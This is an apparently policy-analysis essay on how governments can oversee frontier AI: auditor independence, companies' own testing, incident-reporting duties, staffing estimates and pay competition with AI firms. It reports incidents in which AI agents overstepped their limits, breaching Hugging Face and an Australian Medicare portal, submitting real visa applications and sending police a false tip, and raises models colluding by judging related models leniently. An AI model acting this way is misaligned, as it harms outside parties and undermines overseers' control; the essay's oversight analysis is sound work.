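A chimney's emissions are much easier to audit than an AI model. Two competent teams using the same instruments at the same outlet should get similar readings, so a false reading is easy to spot. Honest red teams can disagree, so a lenient one could say that it tried and failed to break the safeguards. That makes leniency harder to prove in AI and perhaps more tempting. However, AI auditors are few and have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but they think recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight.

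The trial is strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and use it to pay auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover weeks of skilled work and the computing time. It could randomly assign auditors qualified in each subject, though for biological weapons that might mean choosing between two firms. Assignments should probably last several years, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors learning a client's books.

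Somebody would also have to repeat a sample of the tests. A second team could get the same model, tools and number of hours as the auditor, and the auditor would lose its bonus if it had missed something serious that the second team found. One miss might be bad luck, but repeated misses over several audits would suggest that the auditor's testing was poor.

An auditor with guaranteed pay would still need the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid awkward findings for fear of losing access to the next model. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. AI auditors would need a similarly enforceable legal right of access. Otherwise, a developer could punish them by withholding access, even if their fees were guaranteed.

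This is awkward for regulatory markets and for Ball's plan, because both let companies choose their regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would not compete by being lenient, since the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcome. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and the threat achieved little while nobody checked their readings.

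Outcomes are also hardest to check for the risks that worry governments most. A regulator of driverless cars would soon have accident figures to compare, but a year without a biological attack is almost no evidence that a red-teaming company did its job. The government would have to judge the company's methods instead.

### How much expertise licensing takes

Judging those methods takes specialists. Hadfield and Clark concede this, and say their model might ease, but won't remove, the problem of recruiting experts into government. In their example, the licensing panel has to know what a state-of-the-art attack on a model looks like, which AISI's red team spends its time finding out. Ball's commissioners could assess an application with advice from academics, but they would need staff to investigate a private body they suspected of negligence. The non-profit supervisor that Brundage and colleagues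 propose would move much of the work outside government, but officials would still have to understand the standards they approved.

None of these proposals includes an estimate of the staff that would require, but a rough one is possible. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and an auditor examines every one. Repeating one audit in five, as in Gujarat, would mean four repeat audits a year. If each took six people three months, that would require six full-time staff. But the work covers several specialities, including computer security, biology, chemistry and model behaviour, and a team with only one person in each would be fragile. With more than one person in each speciality, and others to assess applicants and update the licence conditions, the government might need 15 to 25 technical staff.

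That is far fewer than AISI has, and the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 could probably manage the work if it had little else to do. CAISI would need most of its present staff. The estimate also assumes the auditors mostly do good work. If the government kept finding serious mistakes in the repeat tests, it would have to redo much more of the work or stop relying on the audits.

A government could easily neglect a team of 15 to 25 people. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and to the FAA's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In both cases, people outside government did the checking, and the state spent too little on making sure they did it well. The team's members would also have to be skilled enough to tell a leading auditor that it was wrong, and the auditor would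 have good reason to hire anyone who could.

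## The case for relying on the companies' own testing

An outside tester, whether an auditor or a civil servant, usually gets a model when it is nearly finished. By then the company's own staff have worked on it for months. They chose its training data, watched its abilities develop and kept records of the earlier versions. The case for relying on them is that governments could not give their own testers this experience by paying them more.

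Suppose a company trains a model for four months and tests it every week. In the ninth week the model begins to find security flaws in ordinary business software, which it couldn't do in the eighth. The company's researchers can compare the two versions, look at the training that happened in between, and change the rest of the training. A government tester who gets the model a month before release may well find the same ability, but can't see when it appeared and can only recommend a change. Doubling the tester's pay wouldn't provide that earlier access, and even someone who joins the government straight from a frontier company knows only the models that existed when they left.

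Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power, because testers may need to train the model further or run thousands of copies of it on long tasks. The developer already has the machines, while government testers are often short of them, especially for classified work.

A developer can also act on a finding the same day, by pausing a training run or switching off a tool. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, according to its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). AISI could only have recommended the suspension. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, began inside companies' own tests. A government laboratory five times the size of AISI would probably have missed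 them if it had received models only shortly before release.

Relying on the companies' own testing doesn't require trusting them completely, because the government would hold them responsible for the results. Aviation has long used a similar approach, called delegation, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff do part of the checking. But an aviation regulator can take that work back, and American AI companies have no regulator that could do the same.

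### Self-policing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to submit new models for government review. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days' access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. According to a law firm briefing, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks under the order, so even this light arrangement keeps some testing inside government.

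Companies decide whether to take part in the reviews under Trump's executive order. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or advance clearance for AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The detailed framework for the new reviews was still confidential in September, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the reviews were. That month, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

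The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers what companies do themselves. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, but not Microsoft. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

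Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls, and notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the ones that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
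|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
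| Board committee | Oversee the others and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor could spend that month helping to write them, but would then be badly placed to criticise them. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will have a large say in what counts as passing.

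No public body has a clear duty to check whether companies are keeping to the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company will aim to have "an independent committee of its board" review its compliance. Independent directors usually don't work for the company day to day, but they answer to its shareholders.

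The nearest thing to an outside check is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board committees are supposed to meet, and probably before most auditors have much to report.

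Prosecutors might do some checking too. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 3 December the department announced guidance for assessing the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, and that officials highlighted independent testing. This gives companies a reason to take their controls seriously. But prosecutors normally look at a compliance programme after they have started an investigation, which is late if the aim is to catch a dangerous model before release.

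### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The obvious objection is that companies judge their own products while racing to sell them, and decide what anyone else finds out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff understood the danger about as well as the case for self-testing assumes, but this didn't help because other people decided what to do.

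Commercial pressure can also make companies cautious, since a company whose models hack strangers may lose customers and investors. On the day of the accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors then.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company determined to hide its failures would not have published these cases, and researchers elsewhere can learn from them. But OpenAI chose what to publish, so nobody outside can tell whether the 19 are nearly all of the cases or a small sample.

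In the worst delay, the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI knew in June and kept quiet for about three months, or it found out only in September because its monitoring had missed the breach. In both cases, the portal's owners could not investigate while the evidence was fresh.

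Anthropic's record shows more clearly where the delay arose. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department, which had processed none of them, on 8 October.

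Anthropic took perhaps two weeks to report the applications, but more than four months to notice the first one. In July another of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police treated it as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

This counts against the claim that developers know their models best. Anthropic ran the tests and was best placed to see what its model had done, but a company can hold records without reading them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that after OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. The speed suggests that much of the evidence was easy to find once somebody looked.

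### Whether a duty to report would be enough

If the evidence is already in the companies' records, governments might obtain it more cheaply through a legal duty to disclose than by employing a large testing staff. A law could require developers to search their logs, report serious incidents within a few days, warn the owner of any system a model had entered, and pay a heavy fine for concealment. The companies would continue to do the testing. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June, it would have had little reason to wait under such a law.

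The United States has moved some way towards this. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. After Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force declared that notification was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that its statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is designing a process for companies to alert federal officials. The incident practices that three federal agencies published in October are voluntary.

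Places that already require incident reporting have found it hard to decide what should trigger a report. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) thinks the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be, as explained in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

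A reporting threshold based on deaths or huge losses would miss a break-in that hurt nobody, which may be the most useful warning a regulator can get. If companies had to report every odd thing an AI agent did, officials could receive thousands of reports and read very few of them properly. Setting a sensible threshold between these extremes requires people who know what agents commonly do.

Reporting duties work better against concealment than against carelessness. A company can only report what it has noticed, and one that must report everything it finds has some reason not to look very hard. The law would therefore also have to require companies to search, for example by checking every week for agents that had contacted systems outside a test. Someone in government would have to judge whether each company's method was likely to find such agents.

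Incident reports also reveal little about dangers that have not yet caused an incident. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may show no sign of it until someone tries. For risks like that, a government would need test results, which it could also require companies to report, but these would be as hard to compare as the scores in system cards. I expect a reporting law would do much more to reduce the risk from runaway agents than the risk from biological weapons.

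### Reading the reports

A generalist reading a report on the visa applications could check whether Anthropic had met the deadline, but would find it harder to tell whether it had fixed the problem. Cutting off the internet during tests prevents that accident, but the model may still tend to work around obstacles, and it may have internet access when customers use it. An official would want to know whether the model recognised that the form was real, and whether Anthropic had searched for visits to all outside websites or only government ones.

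Those questions come most easily to someone who has built and run AI agents. The government would also need security engineers and model-behaviour researchers, as any AI incident investigation does. Somebody would have to compare reports from all the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic might describe the same fault in quite different terms. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with, but the companies' accounts can form one only if they are comparable.

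These specialists could be a much smaller group than AISI's technical staff, since they would investigate particular failures instead of testing every new model for every danger. They would still need access to the models and some computing power of their own. The best way to check a fix is to recreate the situation and see what the model does, and officials who couldn't do that would have to take the company's word that the fix worked.

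## How many experts oversight needs

The number of experts a government needs depends mostly on what it asks them to do. Reading documents takes far fewer people than testing models and investigating incidents would. According to Transformer, 27 companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by September 2025. If the AI Office asked each of them for its paperwork once a year and spent four working weeks on each reply, three people could do all the reading.

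The AI Office has many other duties, and Transformer puts its responsibilities at well over 100. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office now has to assess the replies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that it has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. Amendments still under negotiation in May 2026 could add more work. According to Lawfare, they would make the Office the only supervisor of AI products that a developer builds on its own model, and of AI built into very large online platforms.

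### Competing estimates

Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to expand its team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech news site AI Founders (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). Lawfare had earlier cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by the same year. The letter probably took its number from that report, so these look like a single estimate. Transformer also mentions 160 staff, but that was the planned size of the whole AI Office in late 2025, including people who don't work on the AI Act.

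Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, called in *Getting serious about AI rules* for over 200 staff by the end of 2025 in the two AI Office units responsible for compliance and safety. At the time, by his count, only around 30 people in the Office were working specifically on the Act. He based the figure of 200 on comparisons with other teams. The Commission had promised a team of that size to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain seemed to have over 150 people at its AI Safety Institute without any AI law to enforce. These comparisons make a fair political argument, but they don't show what work the 200 staff would do.

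The Office did not get them. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported 38 people in July 2026. The New York Times found about 40 in the safety unit that September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In the autumn, Voss still complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Politis reports that the Commission has since advertised 40 contract posts in two of the Office's units. If all of them went to the team of 36, it would have 76 people. AI Founders thinks half of the requested 160 would be enough for the Office to enforce the Act systematically instead of waiting for complaints, though it gives no calculation. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If each member gave two weeks a year, the panel would contribute only as much work as three full-time employees.

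In June 2026, a US House committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That uncertainty seems a good reason not to have a cap. Congress would have to pass another law to change the cap, while CAISI's workload could double in a year if companies released more models or the White House gave it new duties.

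### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. The inputs here are an illustration and not a forecast.

Suppose eight developers each make five major releases a year, and a government body tests every release for four kinds of risk, such as hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. If testing a release for one kind of risk takes six weeks of one person's work, the body has 8 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 960 weeks of work a year. An employee works about 40 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, so the body would need 24 full-time testers.

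Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| What the body does | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one release per developer fully, and spends one week per risk on each of the others | 320 | 8 |
| Tests every release, at six weeks per risk | 960 | 24 |
| Does the same, and investigates 20 incidents at 12 person-weeks each | 1,200 | 30 |
| Tests every release, with twice as many releases | 1,920 | 48 |
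| Gives every release to six people for three months | 2,400 | 60 |

The last row assumes that every release gets the same effort as the repeat audits discussed earlier, which takes seven and a half times as many people as the lightest version of the job. The thoroughness of each test therefore matters at least as much as the number of models, and it is also the most debatable assumption. Nobody has shown that six weeks is enough to find what a determined attacker would find in six months.

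Incidents add less to staffing needs than expected, but an estimate of 20 a year may be far too low, since OpenAI alone has disclosed almost that many. The AI Office may not have to investigate all such cases because, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Act generally exempts companies' pre-release testing. If that exemption changed, the Office could immediately need several more staff.

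Oversight bodies also need more staff in busy months than the averages suggest. In the basic example, a release takes 24 person-weeks to test, so finishing within four weeks requires six people. A staff of 24 could handle four releases at once. If six companies launched models in the same month, the body would need 36 testers or have to cut the tests short. A regulator with the power to delay a release could spread the work out, but AISI and CAISI have to fit in with the companies' plans. Specialists can't always cover for one another either. For example, a virologist with spare time is not much help to an overworked hacking team.

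These figures count only the people running tests on a particular model. A regulator also needs lawyers, people to maintain the software and computers, and people to invent new tests, because models learn to pass the old ones. At AISI's 2025 ratio of technical to other staff, a team of 160 would include just under 60 technical people, about enough for the most thorough version in the table if they did nothing else.

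So 160 people seems reasonable, and perhaps slightly too few, for an EU team that examined every major release in depth. But the AI Act doesn't require such examinations, and it lets the Office test models only on limited grounds. If the Office tested five models a year, it would need fewer than eight full-time testers, even if each test took six people three months. Those who want 160 people are implicitly asking for a more active regulator than the Act requires, and their case would be stronger if they said how many models the team should test.

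### What older regulators employ

People who argue that oversight needs many experts usually point to nuclear power, aviation or medicines. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff and oversaw 94 power reactors at 54 plants, which is about 30 people per reactor, or 52 per plant. The true staffing per reactor and per plant is lower, because the NRC also licenses new reactor designs, fuel factories and radioactive materials in hospitals.

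The drug centre at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had roughly 6,000 staff before the job cuts of 2025, and it approved 50 new drugs in 2024. That is about 120 people per new drug, but many of them work on generic medicines, factory inspections and side effects of drugs already on sale. The FAA's certification service has about 1,400 experts, who cover everything from airliners to small parts. Its staffing for a single company is easier to compare with AI oversight. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. An office of that size for each of eight AI developers would employ about 360 people in total.

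These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. At the NRC's ratio, eight AI developers would need 240 overseers if each company counts as a reactor, and 40 major releases would need 1,200 if each release does. Neither comparison is obviously right. Inspectors have to visit each reactor because pipes corrode and operators make mistakes. Millions of people can use copies of the same AI model, so one good test covers every copy until the company changes the model or gives it new tools. AI should therefore need fewer overseers per user than nuclear power needs per reactor.

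Evaluating an AI model takes more expert time in one respect, because the evaluator often has to design the test first, while an NRC inspector checks a plant against rules that engineers have refined since the 1950s. But the NRC and the FDA decide whether a product may operate or go on sale, so they have to examine every application thoroughly enough to defend the decision, whereas AISI can skip a model when its staff are busy.

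Regulators also differ in how much of the work they do themselves. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Two industries of the same size could therefore need very different numbers of officials.

Researchers who study these precedents may be inclined to favor them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, finds that those who draw lessons from a regulator tend to recommend adapting its model. The older agencies are evidence that serious technical oversight can employ hundreds or thousands of people, but weaker evidence of how many people AI oversight needs.

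### How many must be rare experts

*Certified Safe* claims that governments would find 60 technical staff much easier to hire if only a few had to be among the best in the field. It would reserve rare expertise mainly for the senior supervisors who decide on approvals.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that METR has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks from AI agents. If one organisation needs that many people for a single kind of risk, they doubt the AI Office can cover the full range. They also note that the EU's member states are building their own oversight teams and competing for the same people, so Europe's total need is larger than any figure for Brussels alone.

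The comparison with METR is useful, but it probably overstates how many experts a regulator needs. METR does original research, much of which other evaluators can reuse. If METR has already published a way to measure how long an agent can work unaided, a regulator doesn't have to invent one. Covering four kinds of risk would therefore not take four times METR's staff. But a regulator has to deal with whatever companies release, while METR can choose what to study and when.

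The argument in *Certified Safe* has a weakness concerning junior staff. For example, a senior supervisor would immediately understand why it matters that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some of its tests, but would never see this detail unless a junior colleague noticed it. The people who read raw results need to have run tests themselves, though they don't all need to be famous researchers. Junior staff are also needed as future supervisors, most of whom would learn to judge tests by running them.

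A reasonable compromise might be two people with rare expertise for each of the four kinds of risk, so that the body would still have one if the other left. The other 16 testers in the basic example could be good software engineers, security specialists and scientists who learned AI evaluation on the job. That split is a guess. If it is roughly right, about eight people would be hard to recruit, because they would be expensive and any company would want them. Finding the rest would be closer to ordinary technical hiring.

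### Using AI to test AI

AI could reduce the number of people needed for oversight. AISI's red team automates some of its attacks, and AI companies are going further in automating their own work. According to Uuk, Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra cites Anthropic's report that it has shifted a growing share of its development work to AI. AI that can help build models can presumably help test them too.

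Other regulators have been more cautious. In March 2026 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) held a workshop where nuclear regulators and AI experts from 15 member countries and international organisations presented AI tools for tasks such as summarising documents, searching regulations and improving simulations. These office tasks are useful, but they are far from deciding whether a reactor or an AI model is safe. Participants found that narrowly defined projects worked better, and that human expertise remained central to making decisions and interpreting the AI's output, according to crypto.news' *NEA explores use of artificial intelligence in nuclear regulation*.

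The savings depend on which parts of a test take the most time. Suppose the six weeks in the worked example consist of two weeks designing the test, two running it and sorting the outputs, and two working out what the results mean. If AI did all the running and sorting, each risk would take four weeks, and the body would need 16 testers instead of 24. If AI also halved the design time, the body would need 12. But a sensible head of testing might keep all 24 and run twice as many tests, since nobody thinks the current ones find everything. Coverage would then improve, but the wage bill would stay the same.

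AI may help most with incident work. It could read every log from every test and flag each time an agent reached an outside system, which no human team could do. However, owning the technology is not enough, because someone has to decide to look. Anthropic makes some of the best models in the world and still took more than four months to notice the first of its model's visa applications.

A more serious objection is that the overseer would come to depend on the companies it oversees, because they make the best tools. A developer that disliked a finding could restrict the regulator's account or retire the model version on which a year of results depended. If the regulator sent its tests through the company's servers, the company might learn what the regulator was looking for. A model may also share the faults of the model it is checking. If two versions of Claude learned from similar data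 that a certain kind of corner-cutting is acceptable, one may not report it in the other. In the worst case, a model would deliberately judge a related one too leniently.

Governments can reduce some of these risks by checking one company's model with another's, although two models with similar training may miss the same things. They can also run a model on their own computers, which participants in the nuclear workshop saw as a possible answer to concerns about security and data protection. This would also stop a developer from watching the tests or cutting off the service. Most governments would need either a model with freely downloadable weights, which may be weaker than the one under test, or a special agreement with a developer, which would make them partly dependent on that developer again.

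The regulator also needs to know how much its AI misses. It could plant 50 known failures in a large set of logs and count how many the AI finds. If the AI finds 45, it misses about a tenth of failures of the kinds the regulator thought to plant. To find other kinds, people still have to read some of the logs themselves, including many that the AI has marked as harmless. Highly paid experts may find this work dull, but a regulator that cut it to save a few posts would soon have no independent way to tell whether its tools worked.

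## Whether governments can recruit against company pay

Twenty-four testers, about eight of them with rare expertise, would not be a large team for a government to recruit. But nearly all of them could earn more at an AI company, and those with the rarest expertise could earn several times more.

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The AI Office pays less, though its staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. Company salaries are much higher even before shares, which are often the largest part of the package. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees.

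| Employer | Pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | Advertised salaries, September 2025: Transformer |
| US government, ordinary staff | Up to $195,200 | Legal maximum, 2025: America First Policy Institute |
| US government, top posts | Up to $250,600 | Legal maximum, 2025: America First Policy Institute |
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) | Advertised technical salaries, August 2026: AI Security Institute |
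| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | Technical salaries, 2026: Gardhouse and colleagues |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 | Senior technical salaries without shares, 2026: Gardhouse and colleagues |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million on average | Shares only, all staff, 2025: Fortune |

The company figures are rough. Gardhouse and colleagues took theirs from websites where employees report their own pay, and a few very large awards may raise OpenAI's average. Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. Still, a senior researcher who turned down $422,000 plus $700,000 a year in shares to work at AISI would give up more than four-fifths of the package.

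AISI's highest salary is almost identical to the American maximum for ordinary federal staff, so Britain built its team without paying more than the United States could. AISI has an easier market, because companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco. But the federal pay cap can't be the only reason CAISI is so small.

### How unusual the gap is

Governments often pay highly educated people less than companies do, though normally by much smaller amounts. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) matched federal staff with private employees who had similar education, occupations, experience and locations. Federal pay was relatively generous for people with little formal education and relatively poor for people with a great deal of it:

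| Highest qualification | Federal wages compared with private | Wages and benefits together |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 17% higher | 40% higher |
| Bachelor's degree | 10% lower | 5% higher |
| Professional degree or doctorate | 29% lower | 22% lower |

For people with a professional degree or doctorate, the gap between government and private pay was $25 an hour, or about $50,000 a year. Many doctors, lawyers and scientists accept that, but the gap for a sought-after AI researcher could easily be fifteen times as large.

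Part of the reason is that federal pay varies less than private pay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) suggests that federal pay systems limit managers' salaries and make it harder to reward the best performers. An average AI specialist might lose a third of their salary by joining the government, while an outstanding one loses most of it. The CBO's pay comparison can't capture this well because it matches people on traits such as degrees and years of experience. A frontier company may pay two people with the same doctorate and five years' experience vastly different salaries.

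Benefits don't help much either. Federal staff without a doctorate generally get better benefits than their private-sector counterparts, mainly because of pensions. But pensions reward people who stay for many years, so they are worth little to a researcher who plans to leave after two. For people with doctorates, benefits cost employers about the same in both sectors.

### What it would cost to match the companies

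Suppose a government pays experts an average of $200,000 a year and companies pay them $950,000. Closing that $750,000 gap for 100 experts would cost the government $75 million a year. The $950,000 figure is slightly below the seven figures that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn, according to Transformer.

CAISI received up to $10 million for 2026. Even if it spent all of that on closing the pay gap with companies, it could do so for only 13 people, with nothing left for their ordinary salaries or for computers. The House bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, which would close the gap for 26 people. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Closing the gap for 100 people would take three-quarters of that $100 million. The same sum would take up nearly all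 of the £60 million a year that Britain has planned for AISI.

A smaller team changes the picture considerably:

| Average pay gap | 8 experts | 24 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $2 million | $6 million | $25 million |
| $750,000 | $6 million | $18 million | $75 million |
| $1.5 million | $12 million | $36 million | $150 million |

Closing a $750,000 pay gap for each of the eight rarest experts would cost $6 million a year, which the United States or the EU could easily afford. The difficulty is mostly political. An American evaluator on $950,000 would earn more than twice the president's $400,000 salary. Ministers would have to defend such salaries in public, and the head of testing would have to defend them to colleagues earning $150,000.

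The companies could also raise their offers. OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 add up to about $6 billion, a thousand times the $6 million in the example. If a government hired eight people whom OpenAI badly wanted, OpenAI could easily outbid it, so trying to match company pay is unlikely to work. A more realistic aim is to raise salaries enough that people who already want the job can afford to take it. Several governments have tried some version of this.

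### Agencies that escaped the ordinary pay scales

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Law firms and banks paid much more, and so did the federal bank regulators, which had their own pay scales. In January 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to pay salaries comparable to those at the bank regulators.

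Turnover at the SEC fell over the next few years. Higher pay probably helped, but a stock market crash and a recession had also reduced the number of outside jobs. Better pay did not fill vacancies quickly, either. After the Enron scandal, Congress funded hundreds of new posts at the SEC, which struggled to fill them under the normal recruitment rules. So in 2003 Congress passed a second law that let the agency hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competitive process.

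The new pay scale mainly stopped the SEC from being the worst-paying regulator in its field, though it never matched Wall Street pay. The AI Office is in roughly the SEC's old position today. Gardhouse and colleagues find that its salaries are lower than even those at comparable public institutions. Raising pay for 40 technical staff at the Office by $75,000 each would cost about $3 million a year and bring them close to AISI's pay. OpenAI could still hire them, but AISI would have less of an advantage over the Office in hiring.

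AISI's pay advantage over the AI Office is limited to technical jobs, where Britain has made an exception for scarce skills. For policy staff, Gardhouse and colleagues put AISI's salaries at $49,000 to $74,000, below much of the AI Office's range of $52,000 to $109,000.

Congress gave the FDA a more ambitious exception in the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in late 2016, when the agency's drug centre had more than 700 vacancies. The Act let the FDA bypass normal hiring procedures for scientific and technical staff who review medical products, and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. That limit would cover most senior technical salaries at AI companies' European offices, but not the shares employees also receive.

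The FDA's drug centre grew in the years that followed. The new powers probably helped, but the agency also received more money from the fees that drug companies pay, so it is unclear how much the pay rules contributed. In the early 2020s, FDA managers still reported trouble matching industry offers. The FDA's record, like the SEC's, suggests that special pay eases staffing problems but doesn't end them.

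AISI uses an allowance instead of a separate pay scale. Its most senior technical staff get a base salary of £74,605, in line with a civil service grade, plus a technical allowance of £70,395. This lets the government pay a machine learning researcher £145,000 without raising the salaries of everyone else in the same grade. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, which saves the government about £20,000 a year on each person at the top of the scale.

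AISI's rapid growth suggests that the arrangement has worked well for recruitment. Its careers page recently listed no open technical research posts, which could mean that AISI has filled them all, unlike the AI Office, or that it has paused hiring. But Irving and Gal have both left their posts, so an allowance that attracts senior people doesn't necessarily keep them.

AISI's highest salary is also only 2.2 times its lowest, and its two highest grades have the same base salary. A recent graduate may find the offer fairly competitive, but a researcher who has led the training of a frontier model would earn at most £145,000.

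The United States already has some of the powers it would need to go further. According to the America First Policy Institute, agencies can pay annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600, but OPM could designate certain AI jobs for "critical position pay", which can go higher. The administration could therefore choose to offer eight evaluators better terms without a new law from Congress.

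### The American hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

The United States began its biggest attempt to recruit AI specialists in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order directing agencies to hire them quickly. The White House counted more than 150 recruits by April 2024 and more than 200 by July, a little over 20 a month across the federal government.

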